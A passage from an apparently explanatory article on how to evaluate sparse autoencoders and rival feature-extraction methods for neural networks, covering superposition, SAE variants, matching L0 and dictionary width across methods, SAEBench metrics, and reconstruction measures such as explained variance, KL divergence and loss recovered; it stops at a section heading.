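# Evaluating sparse autoencoders and other methods that extract features from neural networks

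## How features are extracted, and what an evaluation has to show

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal signals of a larger one. It rewrites each signal as a sum of a few recurring parts, called features. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to something a person can recognise, such as French text or a woman's name, so that a reader can tell from a list of the active features what the larger network has detected in its input. SAEs have been popular for this purpose since 2023, mostly on language models, and are an alternative to older methods such as principal component analysis. Anyone choosing between the methods needs a way to score features, which is difficult because nobody knows which features the larger network has.

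### Activations and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer it computes a vector of numbers for each token, called the token's activation. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google that many SAE studies use, this vector has 2,304 entries. The individual entries, or "neurons", are hard to interpret because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

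Superposition is the usual explanation. On this hypothesis, which Elhage and colleagues set out in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a network represents features of its input as directions in activation space, and packs in more directions than the space has dimensions. An activation $x$ is then a weighted sum of feature directions,

$$x = \sum_{j} a_j f_j ,$$

where most of the weights $a_j$ are zero on any one input. The $f_j$ are the true features, the directions that the hypothesis attributes to the model. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in small artificial networks, and thought it very unclear how much of the result carries over to real ones.

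When there are more directions than dimensions, they cannot all be at right angles to each other, so a reading along one picks up some of the others. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives the smallest case, in which two features share a single dimension. Each feature has the value 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, and the network stores only the difference, $h = a_1 - a_2$. A decoder can read the first feature as $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and the second as $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. This decoder errs only when both features are present and cancel out, which happens with probability $p^2$. It therefore captures $1 - p/(1-p)$ of each feature's variance, which is about 95% at $p = 0.05$ and rises as the features get rarer. The best linear decoder captures no more than 50% for any $p$. Recovery here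 depends on the features being sparse, which an SAE assumes, and on a nonlinear step, which an SAE includes.

### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns the activation $x$ into a sparse code $z$, and the decoder turns the code back into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}} .$$

The code has one entry per feature, and the function $\sigma$ sets most of the entries to zero. Column $d_i$ of the decoder matrix is the direction of feature $i$, so the second equation can be written as $\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i d_i$. Apart from the constant $b_{\text{dec}}$, this has the same form as the superposition equation. The directions $d_i$ are estimates of the true features, and the values $z_i$ are estimates of the weights. The code is much longer than the activation. The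 Gemma-2-2B SAEs in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) have 73,728 features, 32 for every dimension of the activation, and average between 80 and 320 active features per token. This average is called the SAE's L0.

In the original design $\sigma$ is ReLU, and training minimises a reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 .$$

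The number $\lambda$ sets the relative importance of the two terms. The aim is to limit L0, but gradient-based training can't minimise a count directly, because a small change in a weight usually leaves the count unchanged. Trainers therefore penalise the L1 norm instead, which is the sum of the feature values. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes the side effects of this substitution. The L1 norm penalises large values as well as numerous ones, so features fire too weakly and the reconstruction is less accurate. The penalty can also fall without any gain in sparsity, because halving every feature value and doubling the length of every decoder direction halves the penalty but leaves the reconstruction and the set of active features unchanged. Trainers usually prevent this by holding each decoder direction at length one.

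Most later variants drop the L1 penalty. The TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest entries of the code on each input and zeroes the rest, so the trainer chooses L0 directly. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) scaled it up in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) instead keeps the $n \times k$ largest entries across a batch of $n$ inputs, so some inputs get one feature and others more than 80. After training, a single fixed threshold replaces this selection across the batch. JumpReLU gives each feature its own learned threshold, zeroes any value below it and leaves larger values unchanged. Rajamanoharan and colleagues train it on an L0 penalty, with an approximate gradient for the thresholds.

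Matryoshka SAEs arrange the dictionary differently, and can use any of these activation functions. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the features in a fixed order and require each of several nested prefixes to reconstruct the activation on its own. The early features have to be general, because the smallest prefix contains only those features.

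### Rival extraction methods

SAEs have more in common with their older competitors than the vocabulary suggests. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, write several methods as one problem. Stack the activations of many inputs as the rows of a matrix $A$, and look for a dictionary $V$ and coefficients $U$ that minimise

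$$\lVert A - U V^{\top} \rVert_F^2 ,$$

the total squared error. Only the constraints differ. K-means clustering gives each input exactly one dictionary entry. Principal component analysis makes the directions orthogonal, non-negative matrix factorisation forbids negative numbers in $U$ and $V$, and an SAE computes $U$ with a neural network and caps the number of nonzero coefficients.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the orthogonal directions along which the activations vary most. No linear method with the same number of directions has a lower squared error. But nearly every component is active on every input, and PCA misses whatever does not vary. If all the images in a set show a dog's head, for example, there may be no component that represents dog heads.

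Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions whose coefficients are statistically independent and non-Gaussian. It has no mechanism for making those coefficients sparse, and in practice they are never exactly zero.

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) can add parts together but not subtract them, which tends to produce moderately sparse codes whose parts people find readable. Jourdan and colleagues applied it to text classifiers in *COCKATIEL* (2023). Ranking methods by reconstruction error alone can favour the less stable one, as Fel and colleagues found when they compared NMF with PCA on the image classifier ResNet-50. PCA had slightly lower reconstruction error (0.54 against 0.57), but its directions changed far more when they repeated the extraction on other subsets of the data (0.38 against 0.14, where lower is more stable).

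Two further methods start from a classifier's decisions. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) introduces ConceptSHAP, which learns a small set of concept directions, scores each input by its similarity to them, and sends the scores through a small network back into the classifier's remaining layers. Training favours directions whose scores still let the classifier predict the right label. ConceptSHAP then gives each concept its share of the credit using Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing a joint payoff among players. Credit goes to the whole set first because concepts may be useful only together. In Yeh and colleagues' extreme example, the label is the exclusive-or of several coin flips, and knowing all but one of them doesn't help predict it.

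HI-Concept, introduced by Zhao, Joty and colleagues (2023) in *Explaining Language Models' Predictions with High-Impact Concepts*, builds on this. They objected that such methods can pick up directions that correlate with the prediction without influencing it. They added one loss term for reconstructing the activation and another that rewards concepts whose removal changes the classifier's output.

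The methods therefore differ in the information they receive. PCA, ICA, plain NMF and the ordinary SAE variants use only activations. ConceptSHAP's original objective also uses the dataset's labels, and HI-Concept's uses the classifier's predicted probabilities. NMF and SAEs can be modified to use predictions too. *FACE* (2025) changes NMF so that the factors also retain the classifier's predictions, and *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues, 2025) does something similar for SAEs. Its ClassifSAE is a TopK SAE trained together with a small classifier, which must reproduce the language model's predicted label from a chosen subset of the features. Only that subset, 20 features in the paper's experiments, counts as the extracted concepts, while the other features help with the reconstruction. An evaluator then has to decide what values the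 other features should take. If a method was trained on predictions, any test that scores predictions also partly measures what the method was trained to do.

### Why the training objective cannot settle the question

There is no list of true features to check an SAE against, and its own objective, accurate reconstruction at a given sparsity, fails as a measure of quality at the extremes. Gao and colleagues give the example of a TopK SAE with $k = 1$, which must reconstruct each activation from a single feature. As the number of features grows without bound, every possible activation eventually has a decoder direction pointing almost exactly at it. The reconstruction error goes to zero, but the active feature only shows where the activation lies, which the activation itself already showed. *SAEBench*, a suite of SAE tests by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), gives the same example. Reconstruction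 also becomes trivial as the number of active features approaches the number of dimensions, because almost any set of directions will do.

The same pressure acts on real SAEs, which sit between these extremes. Suppose a model has a direction for female words and another for the name Lily. An accurate code for the token "Lily" has both features active. If the SAE instead gives its Lily feature a direction that is the sum of the two, that feature can replace both, which lowers L0 without making the reconstruction worse. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues found this case, called feature absorption, in a small model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 features had one that fired on "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 features, its counterpart no longer fired on "Lily" because a specialised feature did so instead. The objective also favours two other changes that make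 features worse for a human reader: splitting a general feature into narrow ones, and merging independent features that occur together, so that "red" and "triangle" become "red triangle".

Different sets of features can account for the same activations equally well, a problem examined in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026). Suppose the concepts $c$ are independent standard Gaussian variables and the activation is $x = Gc$. The activations then follow a Gaussian distribution with covariance $GG^{\top}$. Replacing $G$ with $GR$, where $R$ is any rotation, leaves this covariance unchanged but can change every concept direction, so no number of activations is enough to distinguish the two versions. Distinguishing them requires extra assumptions, which is why ICA assumes non-Gaussian coefficients and SAEs assume sparse ones. Whether sparsity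 is enough to determine the features of a real language model is an open question. The paper cites discouraging evidence from studies in which the same SAE, trained on the same data from different random seeds, learned very different features.

### Five claims that a score might support

"These features are good" can mean at least five things, and each calls for its own evidence.

1. The features preserve the activation: $\hat{x}$ is close to $x$.
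2. The features preserve the model's behaviour: with $\hat{x}$ in place of $x$, the rest of the model produces much the same output.
3. The features match concepts that people can name: one of them fires on French text, say, and on little else.
4. People can use the features to change the model: raising or removing a feature alters the output in the intended way.
5. The features are the ones the model uses: its own computation runs through them, so that an explanation in terms of them predicts what the model will do in new situations.

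Shi and colleagues draw finer distinctions, with six levels that range from "some decoder can detect the feature" to "the account predicts counterfactuals it was not fitted to". They warn against assuming that meeting one level guarantees the others, and the same caution applies to the five claims here.

Either of the first two claims can hold without the other. A small reconstruction error may fall on exactly the part of the activation that the next layer needs, and a poor reconstruction can leave every prediction intact, because a classifier's later layers discard much of what an activation contains. Nor does preserved behaviour show that the individual features matter. In Le Bail and colleagues' comparison on the language model BERT, the classifier gave its original answer on 99.5% of inputs when it ran on ICA's reconstruction and on 99.3% with HI-Concept's. Deleting a single concept,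 on inputs where that concept was active, changed 2.5% of the answers for ICA and 29.7% for HI-Concept. Some of this gap is an artefact, since HI-Concept trains on a similar measure, and ICA's components count as active on every input, even where they barely register. Still, one could not have predicted a difference of this size on the fourth claim from the near-tie on the second. HI-Concept also scored much lower than ClassifSAE on coherence, a measure relevant to the third claim that captures how similar in meaning the sentences that activate a concept are.

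The fifth claim interests interpretability researchers most, but a method can score well on the other four even if the fifth is false. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from features they had chosen. Three of the four SAE types they trained explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of those features. They then tested SAEs on real language models, with the SAEs' directions or firing patterns held at or near random values. These SAEs scored 0.73 on a test of targeted edits to the model's output, compared with 0.72 for fully trained SAEs. Successful editing is good evidence for the fourth claim, but it supports the fifth only if trained SAEs do better than near-random ones, and in this experiment they did not.

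## Making two methods comparable before scoring them

Two SAEs can score differently because one method is better, or because one SAE was trained on more text, has a larger dictionary or has more active features per token. An evaluator can attribute the difference to the method only after making these other conditions equal. The number of active features per token (L0) causes the most trouble because many scores depend on it, some architectures cannot set it exactly, and researchers disagree about what it should be.

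### Model, layer and training data

Both methods should be applied to the same layer of the same model, because a ranking from one model may not hold in another. Karvonen and colleagues trained the same types of SAE on Gemma-2-2B and on the much smaller Pythia-160M. Matryoshka SAEs were clearly better at removing an unwanted cue, such as gender, from a profession classifier on Gemma but not on Pythia, perhaps because a model that small represents such concepts only weakly.

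The amount of training text affects some scores more than others. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained four SAE architectures on between 5 million and 500 million tokens. Reconstruction at 25 million tokens was already close to its level at 500 million, and scores for automated interpretability and unlearning showed no consistent trend. But the features kept changing with more data. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of the features learned from 5 million tokens had a close one-to-one counterpart in the 500-million-token SAE, compared with 29% of those learned from 50 million. A small mismatch in training data may therefore be harmless when comparing reconstruction error, but not when comparing which features two methods find.

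The choice of text also matters. When Ghosh and colleagues picked activations for their diversity instead of at random, automated interpretability rose in 79% of matched comparisons, while reconstruction got worse. Researchers who changed both the architecture and the sampling could easily misattribute that gain to the architecture.

Details of the training procedure can reverse a ranking. In the first release of SAEBench (December 2024), ReLU SAEs had relatively little feature absorption. Karvonen and colleagues then improved their ReLU training procedure, and in the new results ReLU SAEs had more absorption than any other type. They believe the earlier SAEs scored well because many of their features were dead, meaning they never fired.

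*Beyond Token Scale* (2026) compares five families of SAE under closely matched conditions. All five use the same layer of Qwen3.5-9B-Base, the same one billion training tokens in the same order, a dictionary of 65,536 features and a BatchTopK budget of 128. They differ in the two things under study: the unit of text that each code represents (a token or a chunk) and what the SAE learns to predict. Token and chunk SAEs can therefore get different numbers of training examples from the same text.

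### Width, number of concepts and labels

A wider dictionary makes it easier to reach a low reconstruction error, so Gao and colleagues consider it unfair to compare errors across widths. Wider SAEs also need more training tokens. On GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, the number needed for convergence grew roughly as the 0.6 power of the number of features. At that rate, an SAE with 65,000 features needs about five times as many tokens as one with 4,000. If an evaluator trains both on the same number of tokens, the wider one may not have converged when they are compared.

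Most tests use only a few features from each dictionary, and that number needs matching too. Removing 20 features removes about 0.5% of a 4,000-feature dictionary but only 0.03% of a 65,000-feature one. Karvonen and colleagues considered this explanation after finding that most architectures were worse at removing an unwanted cue at larger widths. The decline persisted when they varied the number of removed features, so they suspect that wide dictionaries split or absorb concepts. Dictionary size also matters when comparing methods, because a test that picks the best feature for a concept has 65,000 candidates in a wide SAE but only 2,304 in a PCA of Gemma-2-2B.

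PCA is a useful reference point, but it cannot be matched to sparse autoencoders on L0. SAEBench's PCA baseline counts every component as a feature, so its reconstruction is perfect and its L0 is about 2,304.

Labels can be used during training, as in ConceptSHAP, or during the test. In RAVEL, one of SAEBench's tests, the evaluator uses 7,000 labelled examples to learn which features to swap in order to change one fact about a city or a person. Every SAE gets the same examples, so the comparison between SAEs is fair. Karvonen and colleagues also trained a supervised method directly on the task, and it scored 0.87. They treat this score as a ceiling. It would be a poor basis for ranking the supervised method against the SAEs, because the supervised method had more trainable parameters and ten passes through the data instead of two.

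Evaluators can also test two dictionaries at different places in the text without meaning to. To find out whether a feature matters, researchers often switch it off and measure the effect at one of the tokens where it fires. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, points out that the dictionary usually determines which token this is. Noël trained six SAEs from one initialisation, so that each feature had the same meaning in all of them. Apparent disagreement between the dictionaries accounted for 7.6% and 11.9% of the variance in two comparisons, and for almost none once Noël measured every dictionary at the same token.

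### SAEBench and the need for several values of L0

SAEBench is the largest attempt to put these rules into practice. Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs of seven architectures: ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka, Gated and P-annealing. The dictionaries had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 features, with target L0 values of 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640. For each language model, they trained all the SAEs on the same 500 million tokens in the same order. They then scored each SAE on eight metrics. The right-hand column below gives the result for Matryoshka SAEs with 65,000 features on Gemma-2-2B, in the usual range of L0.

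| Metric | What it measures | Do Matryoshka SAEs lead? |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How much of the model's prediction ability survives when the reconstruction replaces the activation | No |
| Automated interpretability | How well a language model predicts a feature's firing from a written description | No |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing features removes knowledge of dangerous biology but spares other knowledge | No |
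| Sparse probing | How well one or a few features predict a labelled concept | Best or near best |
| Feature absorption | How far specialised features take over from a general one | Yes |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether removing a few features rids a classifier of an unwanted cue | Yes |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether removing one class's features harms only that class's classifier | Yes |
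| RAVEL | Whether swapping features changes one fact, such as the country Paris is in, but not another, such as its language | Yes |

Matryoshka SAEs lead on five of the eight metrics, although they reconstruct slightly worse than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs. Ranking the architectures by reconstruction alone would have missed this advantage. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which uses artificial activations with known features, Matryoshka SAEs also found the features best despite poor reconstruction. However, their lead shrinks or disappears in smaller dictionaries, and two of the five metrics are SCR and TPP, which Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, considers too unreliable to use.

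The ranking also depends on L0. Below 100, the architectures differ clearly in loss recovered, with BatchTopK best and ReLU worst. Between 100 and 500, most are about equal. Above 200, Matryoshka SAEs often lose their lead on the other metrics, and wide ReLU SAEs, which do badly on most other tests, score best on one-feature probing. TPP and RAVEL scores are higher when L0 is above 400. Two careful evaluators could therefore recommend different architectures if one worked at L0 = 50 and the other at L0 = 300.

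Many scores rise or fall with L0, so a method tested at one value may look better than its rival only because it had more active features. Karvonen and colleagues therefore advise anyone proposing a new method to train it and its baselines at several values of L0 between 20 and 200, and to compare the full curves of score against L0.

It is easy to give TopK and BatchTopK SAEs equal L0 because their trainers choose it. In ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, L0 depends on the strength of a penalty, so trainers have to search for the strength that produces the L0 they want. Bussmann and colleagues criticise the original JumpReLU evaluation for using whichever SAEs came closest to the desired L0, and so comparing SAEs with significantly different values. Gao and colleagues instead interpolated between the L0 values they had, and *SynthSAEBench* uses a controller that adjusts the penalty during training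 until L0 reaches its target.

### The selection rule at inference

An SAE sets most feature values to zero as part of the method. This is separate from masking, in which an evaluator keeps a chosen set of features and overrides the rest. The rule that determines which values the SAE sets to zero can change between training and evaluation, which affects L0 and reconstruction.

BatchTopK is the main case. Suppose a batch has two tokens and $k = 2$, so four values survive. The first token's feature values are 9, 7, 6 and 1, and the second's are 5, 2, 1 and 0. TopK would keep 9 and 7 for the first token and 5 and 2 for the second. BatchTopK keeps the four largest values overall, which are 9, 7, 6 and 5, so the first token gets three features and the second gets one. Whether a feature counts as active thus depends on which other texts happen to be in the batch. The fixed threshold that takes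 over after training removes this dependence, and Bussmann and colleagues define it as

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_X\left[\min\{\, z_{i,j}(X) : z_{i,j}(X) > 0 \,\}\right].$$

Here $z_{i,j}(X)$ is the value of feature $j$ on input $i$ after BatchTopK is applied to batch $X$. The threshold is the smallest value that BatchTopK keeps in a batch, averaged over many batches. In the example that value is 5.

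Research groups estimate this threshold differently. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) uses the formula above on held-out batches, which gave thresholds from 0.741 to 0.787 for six SAEs. Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets*, choose the threshold at which the average number of active features equals $k$. The formula does not guarantee an average of $k$, and a threshold that gives an L0 of 64 on web text may give a different L0 on computer code. Evaluators should therefore match the L0 they measure on the test data with the inference rule in place.

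### Changing k after training

Training a separate SAE for every value of L0 takes a lot of compute. An alternative is to train one SAE and change $k$ afterwards, which Gao and colleagues tested in 2024. They replaced $k$ in trained TopK SAEs with another value $k'$ and measured the reconstruction error. As $k'$ increased, the error fell until $k'$ was slightly above $k$, then rose substantially, although the language model's predictions suffered less. Gao and colleagues describe this as a kind of overfitting to the training value. It probably happens because the reconstruction loss during training never involves the features ranked below the top $k$, so nothing corrects their values.

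They also replaced TopK with a fixed threshold. The threshold performed as well as TopK when L0 was below the training value, but worse when L0 was above it. Training on two budgets at once, with the loss $\mathcal{L}(k) + \mathcal{L}(4k)/8$, largely removed both problems but slightly raised the error at $k$ itself.

HierarchicalTopK, which Balagansky and colleagues introduced, extends this idea to every budget up to a maximum $K$. Let $\hat{x}_j$ be the reconstruction from the $j$ largest features. The training loss is the average error over all budgets,

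$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \lVert x - \hat{x}_j \rVert_2^2 .$$

A running sum over the sorted features gives all the reconstructions in one pass, so training takes about as long as for an ordinary TopK SAE. On Gemma-2-2B, one SAE with $K = 128$ matched or beat separate TopK and BatchTopK SAEs trained at 32, 64 and 128. Its automated interpretability score was almost the same at 128 active features as at 32, while ordinary SAEs tended to score lower at 128. The advantage ended above 128, and BatchTopK continued to improve up to about 512.

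The same experiments show why lowering $k$ in an ordinary SAE is a poor substitute for retraining. When Balagansky and colleagues reduced $k$ from 128 to 32 in TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, many features fired on fewer than one in 100,000 tokens. A BatchTopK SAE trained at $k = 32$ had fewer such features. Comparing a method trained at L0 = 32 with one reduced from 128 would therefore put the reduced one at a disadvantage. Replacing top-$k$ selection with a threshold at the training value of $k$ matters much less. It lowered a TopK SAE's explained variance from 0.8577 to 0.8511 and slightly raised that of a BatchTopK SAE.

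### Features near the cutoff

A feature just inside the top $k$ can drop out when another feature's value rises slightly, even if its own value barely changes. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested how often this happens when someone rewords a text. They measured the probability that a feature active on one text stays active on another with a similar meaning, a measure taken from *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025). They trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 with all nine combinations of three widths and three values of $k$.

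For rare features, which fire on 0.5% to 5% of inputs, average sensitivity was 0.645 at $k = 32$, 0.591 at $k = 64$ and 0.497 at $k = 128$. SAE width made almost no difference. Reconstruction improved over the same range of $k$, so an evaluator who looked only at reconstruction error would have preferred the SAEs with the least stable rare features. Distance from the cutoff explained much of the lost sensitivity. Of the active features closest to the cutoff, 94.1% dropped out under paraphrase, compared with 0.6% of those farthest away. One feature fell from 128th, the last rank inside the cutoff, to 155th after a paraphrase that kept the sentence's content.

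Some of these losses may be legitimate, because a rare feature can represent a particular wording that the paraphrase removes. Huang and colleagues also averaged the activations of all tokens in a text before checking which features were active, but the SAEs had learned to reconstruct single tokens, so drop-out rates on single tokens could be different. Still, SAEs with the same L0 and nearly the same error can differ in stability. Rare-feature sensitivity on new texts rose from 0.467 to 0.555, with almost no change in reconstruction, when training included an extra term that keeps a text's active features ranked above their competitors after paraphrase. The term gave no improvement on Gemma-2-9B, where fewer inputs had closely spaced values at the cutoff.

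### Whether there is a correct L0

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) argues that not every L0 value in a sweep is a legitimate choice. If the model combines about 200 true features on a typical token, an SAE limited to 50 active latents cannot represent them all, and it lowers its error by mixing features that tend to occur together.

A small calculation shows why mixing pays. Suppose two true features $f_0$ and $f_1$ are at right angles, have length one, and take the value 1 when present. On inputs that contain $f_1$, $f_0$ is also present with probability $q$, and the SAE may fire only one feature. If it fires the pure direction $f_1$, its average squared error is $q$, leaving aside the decoder's constant term. If it fires the mixture $f_1 + q f_0$, the error is

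$$q(1-q)^2 + (1-q)q^2 = q(1-q),$$

which is smaller. At $q = 0.8$ the error falls from 0.8 to 0.16, but the learned feature no longer stands for one thing.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same effect in artificial data with 50 true features, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE trained with L0 = 11 recovered the features exactly. At L0 = 5, a trained SAE mixed them and had a squared error of 2.73, while an SAE built from the true features and held to the same L0 had an error of 4.88. An evaluator who compared the two on a plot of error against L0 would have rejected the correct dictionary. In a smaller example, even an SAE that began training with the true features moved away from them when its L0 was 1.8 instead of the true value of 2. Setting L0 too high also mixed features but left many of them correct, whereas setting it too low damaged every feature.

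In a real model the true L0 is unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose an indirect sign of mixing. If many features contain a share of the same true feature, their decoder directions will be more alike. For an SAE with $n$ features, they compute the average similarity over all pairs,

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \lvert \cos(d_i, d_j) \rvert ,$$

and look for the L0 at which it is lowest. In the artificial data the minimum fell at the true value. On Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, $c_{\text{dec}}$ rose sharply once L0 dropped below about 200, and sparse probing also peaked near 200. Many published SAEs have an L0 below 100, which by this argument is too low.

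The evidence is weaker for language models than for artificial data. In one layer of Gemma-2-2B, the $c_{\text{dec}}$ curve is nearly flat over a wide range of L0, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend using $c_{\text{dec}}$ to rule out bad L0 values rather than to find an exact optimum. There may also be no single best L0, since some features in a BatchTopK SAE at L0 = 750 seemed to fire too often and others too rarely. JumpReLU SAEs, which have a separate threshold for each feature, had their lowest $c_{\text{dec}}$ at an L0 of about 250 to 300. They also did much better than BatchTopK SAEs at probing when L0 was high, so comparing the two architectures at the same high L0 would favour JumpReLU.

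These results conflict with SAEBench's advice. Karvonen and colleagues regard an L0 of 50 to 150 as a reasonable compromise across their metrics and recommend sweeping only up to 200, which is where Chanin and Garriga-Alonso place the best value for Gemma. A sweep that stops there cannot show whether a score has peaked or is still rising. Extending it to 320 and 640, as SAEBench's own SAEs do, would settle that, although Huang and colleagues' results suggest that larger L0s may make rare features less stable in TopK SAEs.

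## Measuring how well the features rebuild the activation

The tests of an SAE that require the fewest resources address the first two of the five claims, that its features preserve the activation and that they preserve the model's behaviour. Evaluators can test each claim with several formulas, and two who choose different ones can report very different numbers for the same SAE.

### Comparing activations

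The simplest score is the mean squared error,

$$\text{MSE} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 .$$

It has no natural scale. Doubling every activation quadruples it, so it cannot be compared between layers or models. Evaluators therefore divide it by the error of a trivial predictor that always outputs the average activation $\mu$. The result is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), and explained variance is the rest:

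$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \mu \rVert_2^2}, \qquad \text{explained variance} = 1 - \text{FVU}.$$

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for a reconstruction that is no better than always predicting the average activation. It can exceed 1 if the reconstruction is worse than that.

Other formulas go by the same name. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) defines explained variance through the variance of the error,

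$$1 - \frac{\sum_j \text{Var}(x_j - \hat{x}_j)}{\sum_j \text{Var}(x_j)} ,$$

where $j$ runs over the entries of the activation. A constant error has no variance, so an SAE that was wrong by the same vector on every input would get a perfect score. Some evaluation code instead computes a ratio for each token and then averages the ratios, which gives tokens close to the average activation much more weight. Suppose one token has a squared distance of 100 from the average and a squared error of 1, while another has a squared distance of 1 and a squared error of 0.5. Dividing the total error by the total distance gives an FVU of 1.5%. Averaging the two ratios gives 25.5%.

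All these scores weight a direction by how much the activations vary along it, which may have little to do with how much the model uses it. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers split a model's vector for a concept into a small part, built from directions that affect which words the model produces, and a remainder. The small part typically held only 6–7% of the vector's variance. When the researchers swapped it for the corresponding part of a second concept's vector, the second concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder. A reconstruction that lost only the small part would therefore look accurate but be nearly useless for explaining those answers.

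Explained variance can at least distinguish trained SAEs from near-random ones. In tests by Korznikov and colleagues, it was significantly higher for the trained SAEs in all 30 comparisons, whereas scores for one-feature probing were significantly higher in 21 and scores for targeted edits in 20. However, high explained variance does not show that an SAE has found the true features. Karvonen and colleagues regard good reconstruction at a given sparsity as necessary but not sufficient.

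### Comparing predictions

A language model's cross-entropy loss is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The rise in loss after substitution,

$$\Delta\text{CE} = \text{CE}(\hat{x}) - \text{CE}(x),$$

measures how much worse the model predicts when it runs on the reconstruction. It depends only on the probability of the correct token. Suppose the model gives three candidate words probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the first is correct. If substitution changes these to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, the loss does not move, although the model's second choice is now a different word.

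Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence registers such changes, because it compares the whole distribution $p$ before substitution with the distribution $q$ after it:

$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_t p(t)\,\log\frac{p(t)}{q(t)} ,$$

averaged over inputs. In the example it is 0.42. A LessWrong post, *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, recommends KL divergence over loss-based scores for this reason. One commenter replied that a reconstruction perhaps need not preserve shifts among wrong tokens, which may be noise. The post's author answered that KL divergence already gives little weight to tokens the model considered unlikely. What KL divergence leaves out is whether the new predictions are better or worse than the old ones.

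A loss increase of 0.2 is hard to judge on its own, so many papers convert it into loss recovered. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) the formula is

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{\text{CE}(\hat{x}) - \text{CE}(x)}{\text{CE}(0) - \text{CE}(x)} ,$$

where $\text{CE}(0)$ is the loss when zeros replace the activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and an SAE that always outputs zeros scores 0. SAEBench's formula looks different but is algebraically the same.

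The score depends heavily on the damaged baseline in the denominator. Suppose the original loss is 2.5 and the loss with the reconstruction is 2.7. If zeroing the activation raises the loss to 12, loss recovered is $1 - 0.2/9.5 = 0.979$. If the evaluator uses a milder baseline, such as replacing the activation with its average, and the loss rises only to 7, the same SAE scores $1 - 0.2/4.5 = 0.956$. A worse SAE, with a loss of 2.9, would score 0.958 against the zero baseline, which is higher than the first SAE's score against the milder one. Shi and colleagues point out that published work uses both baselines, so the scores cannot be compared across papers.

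Zeroing an activation at a middle or late layer damages the model so badly that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. When Gao and colleagues put a 16-million-feature SAE into GPT-4, they measured a loss recovered of 98.2%, but a language model would need only 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute to reach the same loss. They prefer the compute measure, although it requires knowing how loss falls with compute for that family of models.

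Loss recovered can also exceed 1. In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a single SAE on activations from several layers of a small Llama model, using for each token the layer that contributed most to predicting the next one. With 64 active features, substituting the reconstruction lowered the loss by 0.20, for a loss recovered of 1.03. Yet its normalised squared error and KL divergence were worse than a TopK SAE's, so the reconstruction was less faithful to the model even though it improved predictions on average. Zeng and colleagues believe that the SAE removes parts of the activation that don't help the prediction. Another possible reason is that their method uses the correct next token to choose the layer, at test time as well as in training, although, as they note, the activation itself depends only on earlier text.

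For a classifier, evaluators often use recovery accuracy, the share of inputs on which the classifier gives the same answer when it runs on the reconstruction. ICA and HI-Concept nearly tied on this measure in Le Bail and colleagues' comparison. Recovery accuracy does not change if the classifier's confidence in its answer falls from 99% to 51%.

### Errors of the same size with different effects

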